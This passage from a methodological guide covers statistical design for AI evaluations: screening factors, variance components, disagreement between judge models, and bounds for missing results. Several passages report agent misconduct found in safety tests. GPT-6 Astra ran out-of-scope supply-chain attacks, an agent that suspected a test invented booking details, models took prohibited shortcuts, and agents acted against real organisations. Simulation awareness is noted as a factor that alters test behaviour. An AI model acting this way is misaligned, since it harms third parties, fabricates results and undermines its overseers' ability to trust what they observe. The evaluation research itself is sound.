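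In the Singapore institute's runs, the other two models completed the delivery enquiry correctly every time but were never fully safe. The simulated customer in that task was pushy and asked for supplier details that the agent wasn't allowed to share. The pushiness may well have contributed to the safety failures, but the 12 tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much. Measuring its effect would require a second version of the task with a patient customer and everything else unchanged.

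### Realism and tool errors in the joint exercise

Baek and colleagues put a lot of work into realistic tools because of problems in an earlier exercise by the International Network. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants tested two models as agents on fraud and data leakage, running 156 tasks once in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

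All the tools were simulated and performed no real actions, and some behaved differently from the originals. For example, a simulated GitHub search tool didn't support a common search format that the real one accepts, and agents kept using it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures.

Some of those failures looked like safety problems in the results, because a broken tool could lower the pass rate even if the agent did nothing harmful. In tasks where a harmless request could be handled unsafely, an agent failed if it couldn't get the tools to work. When Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rate, their total also included tasks that annotators couldn't judge, often because of technical faults.

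The same fault would make the agent look safer under a different scoring rule, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues excluded safety criteria that a run didn't test, and reported how many they excluded. The excluded share reached 19.1% for one model on one set of six tasks. In one such case, an agent read only the titles of some reports and not the sensitive text. The judge model rated this safe, but a human annotator said that the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove sensitive data.

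Unrealistic tools can also show a model that it is being tested. In the English runs of the joint exercise, at least two outputs from the larger model and five from the smaller one suggested that the agent was aware of being in a simulation. In one, the agent produced false personal data as requested and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Baek and colleagues saw explicit awareness in only one task, a flight booking with a complicated website. When the booking site failed to open, one agent concluded that it was in a test and invented the reservation details, so a tool error changed the behaviour that the evaluators were trying to measure.

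*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AISI, reports that faults in the virtual machines affected 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed in the exercise's separate cybersecurity tests. It recommends reading transcripts to check that every task could be completed. For behaviour tests, the evaluator should also check that every run could reach the risky step. Sorting runs into four groups keeps technical faults out of the safety rate: runs that were harmful, runs that reached the risky step and stayed safe, runs that never reached it, and runs broken by a tool fault.

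### What a rate of 29.2% says about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, UK AISI published results from a simulated cybersecurity test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity. It had also supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

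The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for the other model. If those were the counts, a 95% interval for Astra would be about 18% to 43%, and would cover only variation between runs of this simulation.

The result is good evidence that Astra can act outside its scope in such a situation, and that it did so more often than its predecessors. The chance that it does so while working for a customer is a different quantity, roughly

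P(such a situation arises) × P(attack in that situation without classifiers) × P(classifiers fail to stop it).

UK AISI's 29.2% estimates only the middle term. Suppose, using invented numbers for the other two, that one task in 10,000 resembles the simulation and that classifiers miss 5% of attacks. The product is about 1.5 undetected attacks per million tasks. With other plausible numbers, it could be a hundred times higher or lower.

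The middle term could also differ outside a simulation. UK AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, and it could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may treat a fake target as harmless, as some agents in the joint exercise seemed to do. The behaviour does occur outside simulations. In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on cybersecurity challenges, with live internet access and the classifiers off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

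The September simulation's automated reply to requests for permission may have affected only Astra. Astra often asked before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. An automated "no" might therefore have lowered Astra's rate and left theirs unchanged. UK AISI also tried clearer instructions, which stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, but without a rate for those runs it's impossible to tell how much the clearer wording helped.

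OpenAI's own tests put the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct because they come from different situations. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

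GPT-5.5's behaviour also depended on the test. It completed no attacks in the September simulation but broke the rules in 11.4% of runs in other UK AISI cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those tests counted a wider range of rule-breaking, including prohibited shortcuts.

### Choosing the situations and reporting the rate

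Before writing any scenarios, the evaluator should write down the population of situations that the rate is meant to describe. The description should be specific enough to guide the design, such as "customer service conversations in which the agent can see account records and send emails, with the product's normal filters on" rather than "typical use". For a stress test, the population may be a small set of extreme situations, and the evaluator should say so in the report.

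The next step is to vary the scenario in ways that occur in that population, such as the agent's goal, the user's manner, the sensitivity of the data and the clarity of the rules. Changing one detail at a time shows its effect, and crossing two shows whether they interact, as the threat and the goal did for GPT-4.1. Some settings may not matter. In the joint exercise, the Korean institute tested one model at 11 temperatures, with five runs at each, and found no significant differences in safety.

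The evaluator should then report the rate for each condition. A single average is useful only if its weights match how often the conditions occur. In the invented example below, the evaluator ran a customer service agent 100 times in each of three situations.

| Situation | Leak rate in the test | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 1% | 70% |
| Pushy customer | 10% | 25% |
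| Records with hidden credentials | 40% | 5% |

Pooling all 300 runs gives a leak rate of 17%. Weighting each situation by its share of real conversations gives 5.2%. The evaluator ran each situation equally often, which unintentionally gave hidden credentials a third of the weight in the pooled figure. In the joint exercise, the mix of tasks depended partly on which public datasets were available, and one of them supplied 28 fraud tasks while another supplied four. UK AISI's ten incidents in 122 runs give a pooled rate of 8.2%, but Claude Mythos 5 caused most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol caused others, so the figure doesn't describe any of the seven models well.

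If the evaluator doesn't know how common each situation is, it's better to report the range instead of the average. For Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, that range was 2% to 84%.

An error bar on a pooled rate can also be badly misleading. The average over those eight goals is 34.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points if the 800 runs are treated as a single sample. If the goals were a random sample of those that companies assign to their agents, the standard error would be about 10 points, because the rates differ so much from goal to goal. More runs per goal would hardly reduce that error, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should usually add scenarios before repeats.

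Finally, evaluators should report the rate with its test conditions: the model version, the scenario and goal, the tools, which safeguards were on or off, and what counted as a violation. The version matters because results go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by December 2026. The September rate for its predecessor may not apply to this model.

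## Measuring the variation with a small pilot study

Published effect sizes come from other models, benchmarks and setups, so they are only a guide to which factors to check. To learn how much a factor matters in their own evaluation, evaluators have to vary it in a small experiment before the main run. If many factors are in doubt, a screening test can identify the few that affect the score. A crossed pilot then measures how much variance each of those adds.

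### Screening seven factors in eight runs

A *Plackett-Burman design* can test seven factors in eight runs. It changes several settings at once, in a pattern that lets all eight runs contribute to the estimate of every effect. Changing one setting at a time also takes eight runs, one at the normal settings and one for each change, but each effect is then the difference between just two runs. Analytical chemists use Plackett-Burman designs in ruggedness tests, which check that a method still works after small changes in temperature or acidity. Germa (2015) traces the laboratory procedure to Youden's work of 1967.

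*Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2006) explains how to build the design. Each factor has two settings, written + and −. The first run uses the pattern + + + − + − −. Each of the next six runs takes the previous pattern and moves its last sign to the front. The eighth run sets every factor to −.

The table applies this design to an invented coding evaluation. The + settings are high reasoning effort, a long reply limit, the second of two prompts, extra memory, a higher temperature, the second of two providers and longer tool descriptions. Every run uses the same items.

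| Run | Effort | Reply limit | Prompt | Memory | Temperature | Provider | Tool text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 70% |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 62% |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 60% |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 60% |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 62% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 60% |
| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 70% |
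| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 60% |

A factor's effect is the average score of the four runs at + minus the average of the four runs at −. The high-effort runs (1, 4, 6 and 7) average 65% and the medium-effort runs average 61%, so the effect of effort is 4 points. Each of the other six factors is at + in two of the high-effort runs and two of the medium-effort runs, so its own effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other.

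Rerun noise sets a limit on what the test can detect. If repeated runs at the same settings have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of an effect from N runs is

SE(effect) = √( 4s² / N ).

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for coding agents. With that much variation, eight runs give a standard error of 1.1 points for each estimated effect, compared with 2.1 points if the same number of runs were used to change one factor at a time. Even with the better design, an effect of less than about 2 points could easily be noise.

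An evaluator who doesn't know s can estimate it with a slightly larger design. A 12-run design has room for 11 factors, so seven real factors leave four spare columns. Vander Heyden and colleagues assign spare columns to dummy factors, whose + and − settings change nothing, and recommend having at least three. The difference between a dummy factor's + and − runs shows how large an effect noise can produce. With four dummy factors, a real factor's effect has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 if s is known precisely. LCGC Europe, a trade journal for chromatographers, lists designs of 8, 12 and 16 runs as the usual choices for seven factors.

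The evaluator also has to choose two settings for each factor. Vander Heyden and colleagues advise a range slightly wider than the differences expected between laboratories. For an evaluation, that could mean the smallest and largest memory limits other evaluators are likely to use. The result applies only to the settings tested, so if two providers give similar scores, a third may still differ.

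The runs should be done in random order. If all four high-effort runs happened on a busy afternoon, slow replies would look like an effect of effort. Adding one run at the normal settings before the eight and one after would help reveal drift in the service.

### An interaction that looks like a main effect

The scores in the invented table depend only on effort and the reply limit. The model scores 60% with a short limit at either level of effort, 62% with a long limit and medium effort, and 70% with a long limit and high effort, so high effort helps only when the limit is long. Even so, switching to the second provider also appears to lower the score by 4 points, because its four runs average 61% and the first provider's average 65%.

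The mistake arises because the second provider appears in exactly those runs where effort and reply limit have different signs. Comparing the providers therefore also compares runs where the signs match with runs where they differ, and that difference is the interaction between effort and reply limit. The provider comparison also includes the interaction between prompt and temperature and the one between memory and tool descriptions.

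An interaction can also hide a real effect. If the second provider had truly been 4 points better, the design would have shown no difference between the two.

Using 12 runs spreads this problem out without removing it. According to Wikipedia's *Plackett–Burman design*, a version whose number of runs is a power of two, such as eight, is identical to a fractional factorial, a design that runs a chosen fraction of all possible combinations. Each two-factor interaction falls entirely on one column in the eight-run version, while in the 12-run version a third of it appears in every column that belongs to neither factor, including the dummy columns.

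Vander Heyden and colleagues consider interactions between factors negligible in a ruggedness test, where all the changes are small. That assumption is much weaker for AI evaluations. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in one harness and 3 points in the other. A screening test should therefore produce a list of factors that may affect the score, for further checks.

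The smallest check is to change only the suspected factor and repeat that comparison a few times. A more thorough check is to run all eight combinations again with every sign reversed. In the example, effort and reply limit would match in the same rows as before, but those rows would now use the other provider, so the provider's apparent effect would be +4 points. Averaging this with the original −4 gives zero. A real provider effect would keep its sign and remain after averaging.

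### From two settings to a crossed pilot

Comparing two prompts shows whether those two differ. To learn how much scores vary across all the prompts an evaluator might have used, the pilot needs more than two prompts and has to run every item under every prompt, which is called a *crossed design*. It should also repeat at least some item-prompt combinations to measure rerun noise.

The method for analysing such data, *generalizability theory*, comes from educational testing, where exam results vary with the questions and the markers. It treats an observed score as one sample from the many that the tester could have taken with other questions or other markers. The analysis first estimates how much variance comes from each source, then predicts the error of any design the tester might use. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the traditional names for these steps, the G-study and the D-study.

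With items, prompts and reruns, each answer is the sum of five parts: the overall average, an item effect, a prompt effect, an item-by-prompt effect and rerun noise. The variance of each part except the constant average is a *variance component*:

- *item*: how much items differ in how often the model gets them right, averaged over prompts
- *prompt*: how much prompts differ in the average score they produce
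- *item-by-prompt*: how much a prompt helps on some items and hurts on others, beyond its average effect
- *rerun*: how much the answer to the same item under the same prompt varies

If the main evaluation runs N items under each of V prompts, R times each, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = item/N + prompt/V + item-by-prompt/(NV) + rerun/(NVR).

The square root is the standard error. More reruns reduce the last term and nothing else.

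### Getting the components from the pilot

The prompt component is smaller than the raw variance of the prompts' average scores. Those averages also differ because of item-by-prompt effects and rerun noise in the pilot, so the evaluator has to subtract both:

prompt = variance of the prompt averages − item-by-prompt/N − rerun/(NR).

Here N and R are the numbers of items and reruns in the pilot. Item difficulty needs no correction because every prompt is paired with the same items. The result can be negative if the prompts differ by less than noise alone would usually produce, in which case evaluators normally set it to zero. Statistical software for mixed models does these calculations and can also handle a table with missing entries.

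The evaluator needs repeat runs of the same item-prompt pair to separate the item-by-prompt component from rerun noise. Romanou and colleagues computed their brittleness scores without repeat runs. Separating the two components helps the evaluator decide how many reruns to do, but it is unnecessary if the main evaluation will use each item-prompt pair only once, because the formula then divides both components by the same number.

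Each repeat must be a new reply from the model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected repeated scores from judge models through a service that stored earlier replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Checking that each reply has its own identifier would catch this.

### Spending 1,000 calls

Suppose a pilot study gives variance components of 0.10 for items, 0.0004 for prompts, 0.02 for item-by-prompt effects and 0.04 for reruns. These invented figures match the earlier example of a model that scores 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. The evaluator can make at most 1,000 calls to the model.

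The table shows how much each component adds to the variance of the average score under four designs. The variances are in squared points, so a value of 4.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Use of the 1,000 calls | Item | Prompt | Item-by-prompt | Rerun | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 items, one prompt, three reruns | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.83 points |
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.37 points |
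| 500 items, each under two prompts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.14 points |
| 1,000 items divided among five prompts | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.55 points |

Three reruns per item give the worst result, because they use up calls that could have gone to new items. Adding a second prompt, as in the third design, improves the result even though it halves the number of items. The divided design gives the best result because each item runs under only one prompt, so the evaluator can add prompts without reducing the number of items. For this design, divide the last two terms of the formula by 1,000, the number of item-prompt pairs run, instead of by N times V.

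The pilot comes first because the divided design can't estimate the components by itself. When an item appears only once, under one prompt, a wrong answer may be due to a hard item, a prompt that suits the item badly, or chance variation in the model's output.

The five groups in the divided design offer a rough check on the total without any pilot. The variance of their average scores, divided by five, estimates the variance of the overall score. But an estimate from only five groups is so uncertain that the 95% interval must extend 2.78 standard errors each way. With a standard error of 1.55 points, the interval extends 4.3 points each way, compared with 3.0 if the evaluator already knows the components well.

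A factor's share of the variance also depends on the design. In this example, prompts account for only 0.25% of the variance of a single answer. With 1,000 items under one prompt, they account for 71% of the variance of the average score, because averaging over items shrinks the variance from other sources. A percentage from someone else's pilot therefore means little unless you know the pilot's design.

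### Sampled factors and fixed factors

A factor's variance belongs in the error bar only if the settings tested are a sample from a larger set that the score should describe. If the score should describe only one published prompt, the prompt is fixed and its variance term drops out of the formula.

Messing treats items and prompts as sampled and temperature as fixed, because a temperature is more like a dose someone sets than a draw from a population. The same argument applies to reasoning effort and time limits. Separate scores at each time limit, for example, are more useful than an average across them.

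If a benchmark always uses the same three judge models, they are fixed. If each laboratory picks its own, the judge is in effect one draw from those available, and differences in leniency between judges add to the uncertainty. Messing labels judges as fixed in the statistical model but includes variation between them when calculating the error bar. For a panel that never changes, this makes the error bar wider than it needs to be, and in Messing's simulations it contained the true value 99–100% of the time.

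### How many prompts or judges a pilot needs

A component estimated from three or four settings is very uncertain. Suppose a pilot finds a standard deviation of 2 points between prompts. The table shows the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, assuming that the prompts' average scores are random draws from a normal distribution and that the pilot has enough items to measure each average precisely.

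| Prompts in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
| 4 | 1.1 to 7.5 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 points |

A pilot with three prompts can't show whether the effect of prompt choice is trivial or larger than every other source of error. More items or reruns wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few prompts. The same applies to judges, harnesses and providers.

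Small pilots also have few items, which makes the estimate less precise. A pilot that runs 30 items under five prompts, twice each, takes 300 calls. With the invented components, the expected variance of the prompt averages is 0.0017, of which only 0.0004 comes from the prompts. The estimate of the prompt component has a standard error of about 0.0012, three times the size of the component. This pilot would usually detect a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts, but it can't measure one of 2 points. Even with 200 items and ten prompts, which takes 2,000 calls, the standard error would be 0.0003.

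A 2,000-call pilot makes little sense for a single evaluation of 1,000 calls. A large pilot is worthwhile if many later evaluations will use the same benchmark and similar models. Otherwise, the evaluator can run a small pilot to look for large effects, divide the items among several prompts regardless of the result, and calculate the error bar with a cautiously high value for the prompt component.

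The intervals in the table also assume that no prompt is very different from the rest. One faulty template can dominate the estimate, as the template that Messing excluded from MMLU would have done. The evaluator should therefore read some replies under each prompt before calculating anything.

### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing extends the formula to whole evaluation pipelines in a framework called total evaluation error. The statistical model has effects for items, prompts, temperatures and models, where "model" can mean either the judge or the model under test. It adds interactions between pairs of these, leftover error for each combination, and rerun noise. A harness counts as a kind of prompt, because it sets the agent's instructions. With M judges, the formula gains three main terms:

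judge/M + item-by-judge/(NM) + prompt-by-judge/(VM).

The clearest example comes from AILuminate, a benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's response is safe. Messing gave 36 of its test prompts to four models and kept 141 responses. Three judge models scored each response, using five versions of the judging instructions and eight reruns.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
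|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | Under 0.5% |

The judges disagreed mainly about a small group of responses, since 94% of the ratings were "safe". The three judge-related terms together made up 73% of the variance. Dropping any one judge left that share between 68% and 83%, so the result did not depend on any one judge.

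The figure for prompt wording covers only the instructions given to the judges. The responses being judged stayed the same throughout, so the test can't show how much the tested models' scores depend on their own prompts. The prompt-by-judge term of 12.4% means that some wordings made one judge stricter and another more lenient. These shifts nearly cancelled in the average over judges, but they would not cancel for an evaluator who uses a single judge.

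Messing used the components to compare 360 possible designs. Three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The full set of five instructions, three judges and eight reruns would cost 120 times as much as one of each and reduce the error by only another 5%. For an evaluator who can't spend more, trading some items for extra judges would reduce the standard error by just 9%.

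### MMLU and Chatbot Arena

On MMLU, by contrast, where an answer key replaces the judges, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score. Another 10.5% came from questions that were easier for some of the three tested models than for others, and 6.7% came from the models' different overall levels. The prompts contributed 2.7%, which rose to 6.1% when Messing repeated the analysis on the log-odds scale, which suits right-or-wrong answers better.

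Messing then simulated three ways to allocate the same number of calls. The first repeated every question three times under a single prompt, the second used as many questions as possible under one prompt, and the third was based on the results of a 30-question pilot. The pilot-guided design added questions first and then prompts. Its error was about half that of the second design when the number of calls was large and both had used every available question. The gain therefore matters most for small benchmarks. The pool here had only 200 questions, and an evaluator with the full MMLU would have thousands more before running out.

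Messing had three judges score 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches between models' answers, using five versions of the instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. The usual interval, from one judge and one version, had reasonable coverage with 100 matches per sample but only 78% with 2,000, because it had narrowed around one judge's scores. The interval that included variation between judges and prompts kept coverage at or above 95%.

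The true value in that test is the panel's own average, so good coverage doesn't show that the panel was right. Messing separately compared the judges with human votes. On a five-point rating scale, averaging over judges and instructions raised agreement with individual voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges picked the better answer instead, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

In Messing's projections, averaging over several judges was the most useful single change wherever judges did the scoring. The next most useful was adding items on AILuminate and adding versions of the instructions on Chatbot Arena. On MMLU, which has no judge, adding questions helped most. These differences support Messing's case for running a pilot instead of borrowing the percentages. In simulations with the standard assumptions, the method always identified the most useful change to a design. The results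 of a real pilot depend on which prompts and judges the evaluator includes, and if all the judges are similar, the pilot will underestimate the judge component.

The framework also doesn't separate out cases where a judge favours one of the tested models, and the tests covered only English tasks with models served through commercial interfaces. MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work. The findings don't obviously favour MLCommons, because they count against relying on a single judge, and AILuminate has used one evaluator, trained by MLCommons, since version 1.2. Because of that change, the 43.8% figure doesn't describe the benchmark's current scoring. Independent replications would still be valuable, especially with more than three judges.

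### Judges that rank systems differently

If a judge is equally lenient towards two systems, the error cancels when an evaluator compares them, but it doesn't cancel if the judge is lenient towards one and harsh towards the other. Anand measured this *system-by-judge* component in September 2026 with nine judges and 42 systems (14 models, each run under three prompts). The judges scored answers from 0 to 5 on items from three public benchmarks and from a set that Anand selected.

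Anand summarises the results as reliability, the share of variance in the measured scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability can't exceed

ceiling = system / (system + system-by-judge).

The formula does not include the number of items. Adding items averages out each system's luck with particular questions, but the same judge scores every item, so the judge's preference for a system remains in full and can be reduced only by adding judges.

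The ceiling depends heavily on which models serve as judges. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. The table compares all nine with the six current models among them. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, with 30 items and three reruns.

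| Benchmark | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, based on nine | Judges needed, based on six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The estimated ceiling for a single current judge on MT-Bench is 0.798, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so Anand's conclusion that such a judge can't reach 0.8 with any number of items is too strong. The formula does imply, whatever the estimates, that more items can't raise the ceiling.

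Changing the scoring method can help more than adding judges. The ceilings above come from a general rubric that Anand applied to every benchmark. With MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling for a matched set of systems and items rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling reached 0.986, although that test covered only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Running every comparison in both orders balances out this bias.

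Reliability also depends on how much the systems differ. Including very weak models increases the real differences between systems and makes any judge look more reliable. An evaluator who wants to tell two leading models apart should therefore run the pilot on models of similar strength.

### Disagreement between models on other texts

Studies outside AI evaluation find similar disagreement when language models rate texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that were shared across models, and 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall. The remaining 32.2% came from differences between models that varied by transcript,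 together with any rerun noise. These two sources can't be separated because each model apparently gave only one score per transcript and measure.

Clearer instructions didn't guarantee that the models would agree. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked them to count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Only 4% of the variance in that ratio came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, compared with 74% for sentiment. Language models often count words badly, so an ordinary program might have worked better than any judge.

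Averaging all seven models gave reliable rankings of the transcripts for 10 of the 13 measures, but reliable absolute scores for only 5. A panel of a few judges may therefore be enough to decide which of two systems gives safer answers, but not to establish that a system is safe 97% of the time. The study mostly used inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

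### Errors that all the judges share

A crossed pilot measures disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They compared the ratings with those of trained human observers and with a measure of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers, and their ratings were often negatively correlated with the pupils' learning.

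Hardy and Kim then split the error in predicting pupils' learning by source, using the same kind of analysis as Messing. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of it. Combining several models made the match with learning worse, because averaging removed the differences between models and kept the errors they shared. Pupils' learning is a noisy measure that depends on much more than one recorded lesson, so some of the remaining error has nothing to do with the models, but this noise does not explain why combining them worsened the match.

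If the judges in a pilot shared an error, the judge component would be small and the error bar narrow. The most direct way to detect a shared error is to have reliable people label some of the pilot's items. If the judges call 95 of 100 responses safe and careful human reviewers call 85 of the same 100 safe, the 10-point difference is an estimate of the judges' bias.

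## Bounding the effect of factors that were not varied

A pilot can cover only a few factors. An evaluator may have no second cluster to test the effect of hardware, or may have only another laboratory's logs. The evaluator can still bound how far an untested factor could have moved the score. This section describes four methods, starting with the one that needs the weakest assumptions. Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the missing results. A multiverse analysis needs a list of reasonable choices, and an allowance needs a judgement about the size of an effect. Comparing several evaluators' results requires assuming that those evaluators are a fair sample of everyone who might have run the test.

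### Worst-case bounds for missing results

A *worst-case bound* gives the lowest and highest score consistent with the data when the evaluator assumes nothing about the results they didn't observe. The economist Charles Manski developed the approach for problems such as surveys in which some people don't reply. Suppose a benchmark has N items, the model solved k of them, and m items never produced a result. Then

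k/N ≤ score on all N items ≤ (k + m)/N.

The lower bound counts every missing item as a failure, and the upper bound counts every missing item as a success.

OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports SWE-bench results on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks, which the company had validated on its own infrastructure. Suppose a model solved 334 (an invented number) of the 477 tasks, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 must lie between 66.8% (334/500), if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 71.4% (357/500), if it solved them all.

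The 70.0% figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark only if the model would have solved the missing tasks at about the same rate as the others. It might not have, because evaluators don't drop tasks at random. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, tasks that fail to run typically have tests that need network access, or use versions of a code project that clash with the software they depend on. Such faults may be concentrated in a few projects, which could be easier or harder than average.

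The width of the bounds equals the share of missing items. It is 4.6 points for OpenAI's 477 tasks, 3.2 points for the 484 that Epoch AI runs, and 2.2 points for the 489 that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic later repaired the missing tasks and ran all 500, which reduces the width to zero. Epoch AI expects its exclusions to have a negligible effect on scores, which may well be right, but the worst-case bounds do not depend on that judgement.

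Outside information can narrow the bounds. Suppose other evaluators have run the 23 missing tasks, and models of similar strength solved between 40% and 90% of them. If the same holds for this model, its score on all 500 tasks is between 68.6% and 70.9%. The evaluator should state that assumption beside the result.

These bounds apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. To bound the score for the larger population of similar tasks, the evaluator also has to include sampling error. A simple and slightly conservative way to do this is to extend the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives 62.7% to 75.4%.

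The same calculation works for unreadable answers and failed requests. For example, when Epoch AI compared providers, it counted failed requests as wrong, which gives the lower bound for each score. Adding the share of requests that failed gives the upper bound.

### Bounds for a faulty test environment

Worst-case bounds can show that a fault might explain an apparent difference between two models. In the cybersecurity tests of the international agent exercise, Seah and colleagues searched transcripts for phrases that suggest a fault in the virtual machine, such as "Service unavailable". They found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tests included Intercode, a set of hacking puzzles that each agent tried ten times. The table treats every failed attempt with a suspected fault as a missing result, and assumes that these percentages apply to the runs with the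 original prompt.

| Agent | Measured success rate | Attempts that failed with a suspected fault | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 4.2% of all attempts | 67.5% to 71.7% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 17.4% of all attempts | 56.5% to 73.9% |

Model E's measured lead is 11 points, but the ranges overlap, so the faults could in principle account for all of it, though they probably don't. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, which stronger models would probably have found. But a keyword search misses any fault that produced a different message, so the upper limits are true worst cases only if the search found every affected attempt.

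### Why counting crashed tasks doesn't bound the effect of a memory limit

Suppose a strict memory limit crashed 20 of 500 tasks. Counting all 20 as wrong and then all 20 as right gives bounds that are 4 points apart. The memory limit could still have changed the score by more than 4 points, because it could also have affected results on the tasks that didn't crash.

The bounds cover only the case where those 20 tasks finish and every other result stays the same, but more memory could change other results too. An agent might respond to an out-of-memory error by switching to a slower method and then run out of time, which the log would record as an ordinary failure. It might also check how much memory the machine has and never try a method that would have worked with more. In Anthropic's experiment, the score rose by more than the fall in crashes could explain.

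Let Y(strict) and Y(generous) be a task's results under the strict and generous memory limits. For the 480 tasks that finished, the evaluator observed Y(strict) but wants to know Y(generous). Y(generous) is therefore missing for all 500 tasks, and without further assumptions the bounds run from 0% to 100%. Assuming that extra memory never turns a success into a failure raises the lower bound to the measured score but leaves the upper bound at 100%. To get a useful answer, the evaluator has to run a random sample of tasks under both limits, including tasks that finished without a crash.

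If the model has no information about a cap on reply length, counting the truncated replies first as wrong and then as right bounds the cap's effect. The model writes the same text with or without the cap until it reaches the limit, so raising the cap changes only those replies, apart from ordinary randomness. The bound no longer holds if the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left, because the model may then shorten its reasoning on every item.

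### Trying every reasonable choice

Many decisions in an evaluation have several defensible options, such as how to score a refusal or whether to include a task with a known fault. A *multiverse analysis* calculates the result under every reasonable combination of options. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, a psychology paper about the choices researchers make when they turn raw data into a dataset. The procedure is:

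1. List each decision and its reasonable options.
2. Combine the options in every possible way, and drop combinations that contradict themselves.
3. Run the same analysis on each resulting dataset.
4. Show all the results, along with the choices that led to each.

Steegen et al. demonstrated this on two published studies of whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity. The original researchers reported that the effect differed between single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012 in the first study. To get that result, they had to make five decisions, including which days of the cycle counted as fertile and whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from other papers by the same research group.

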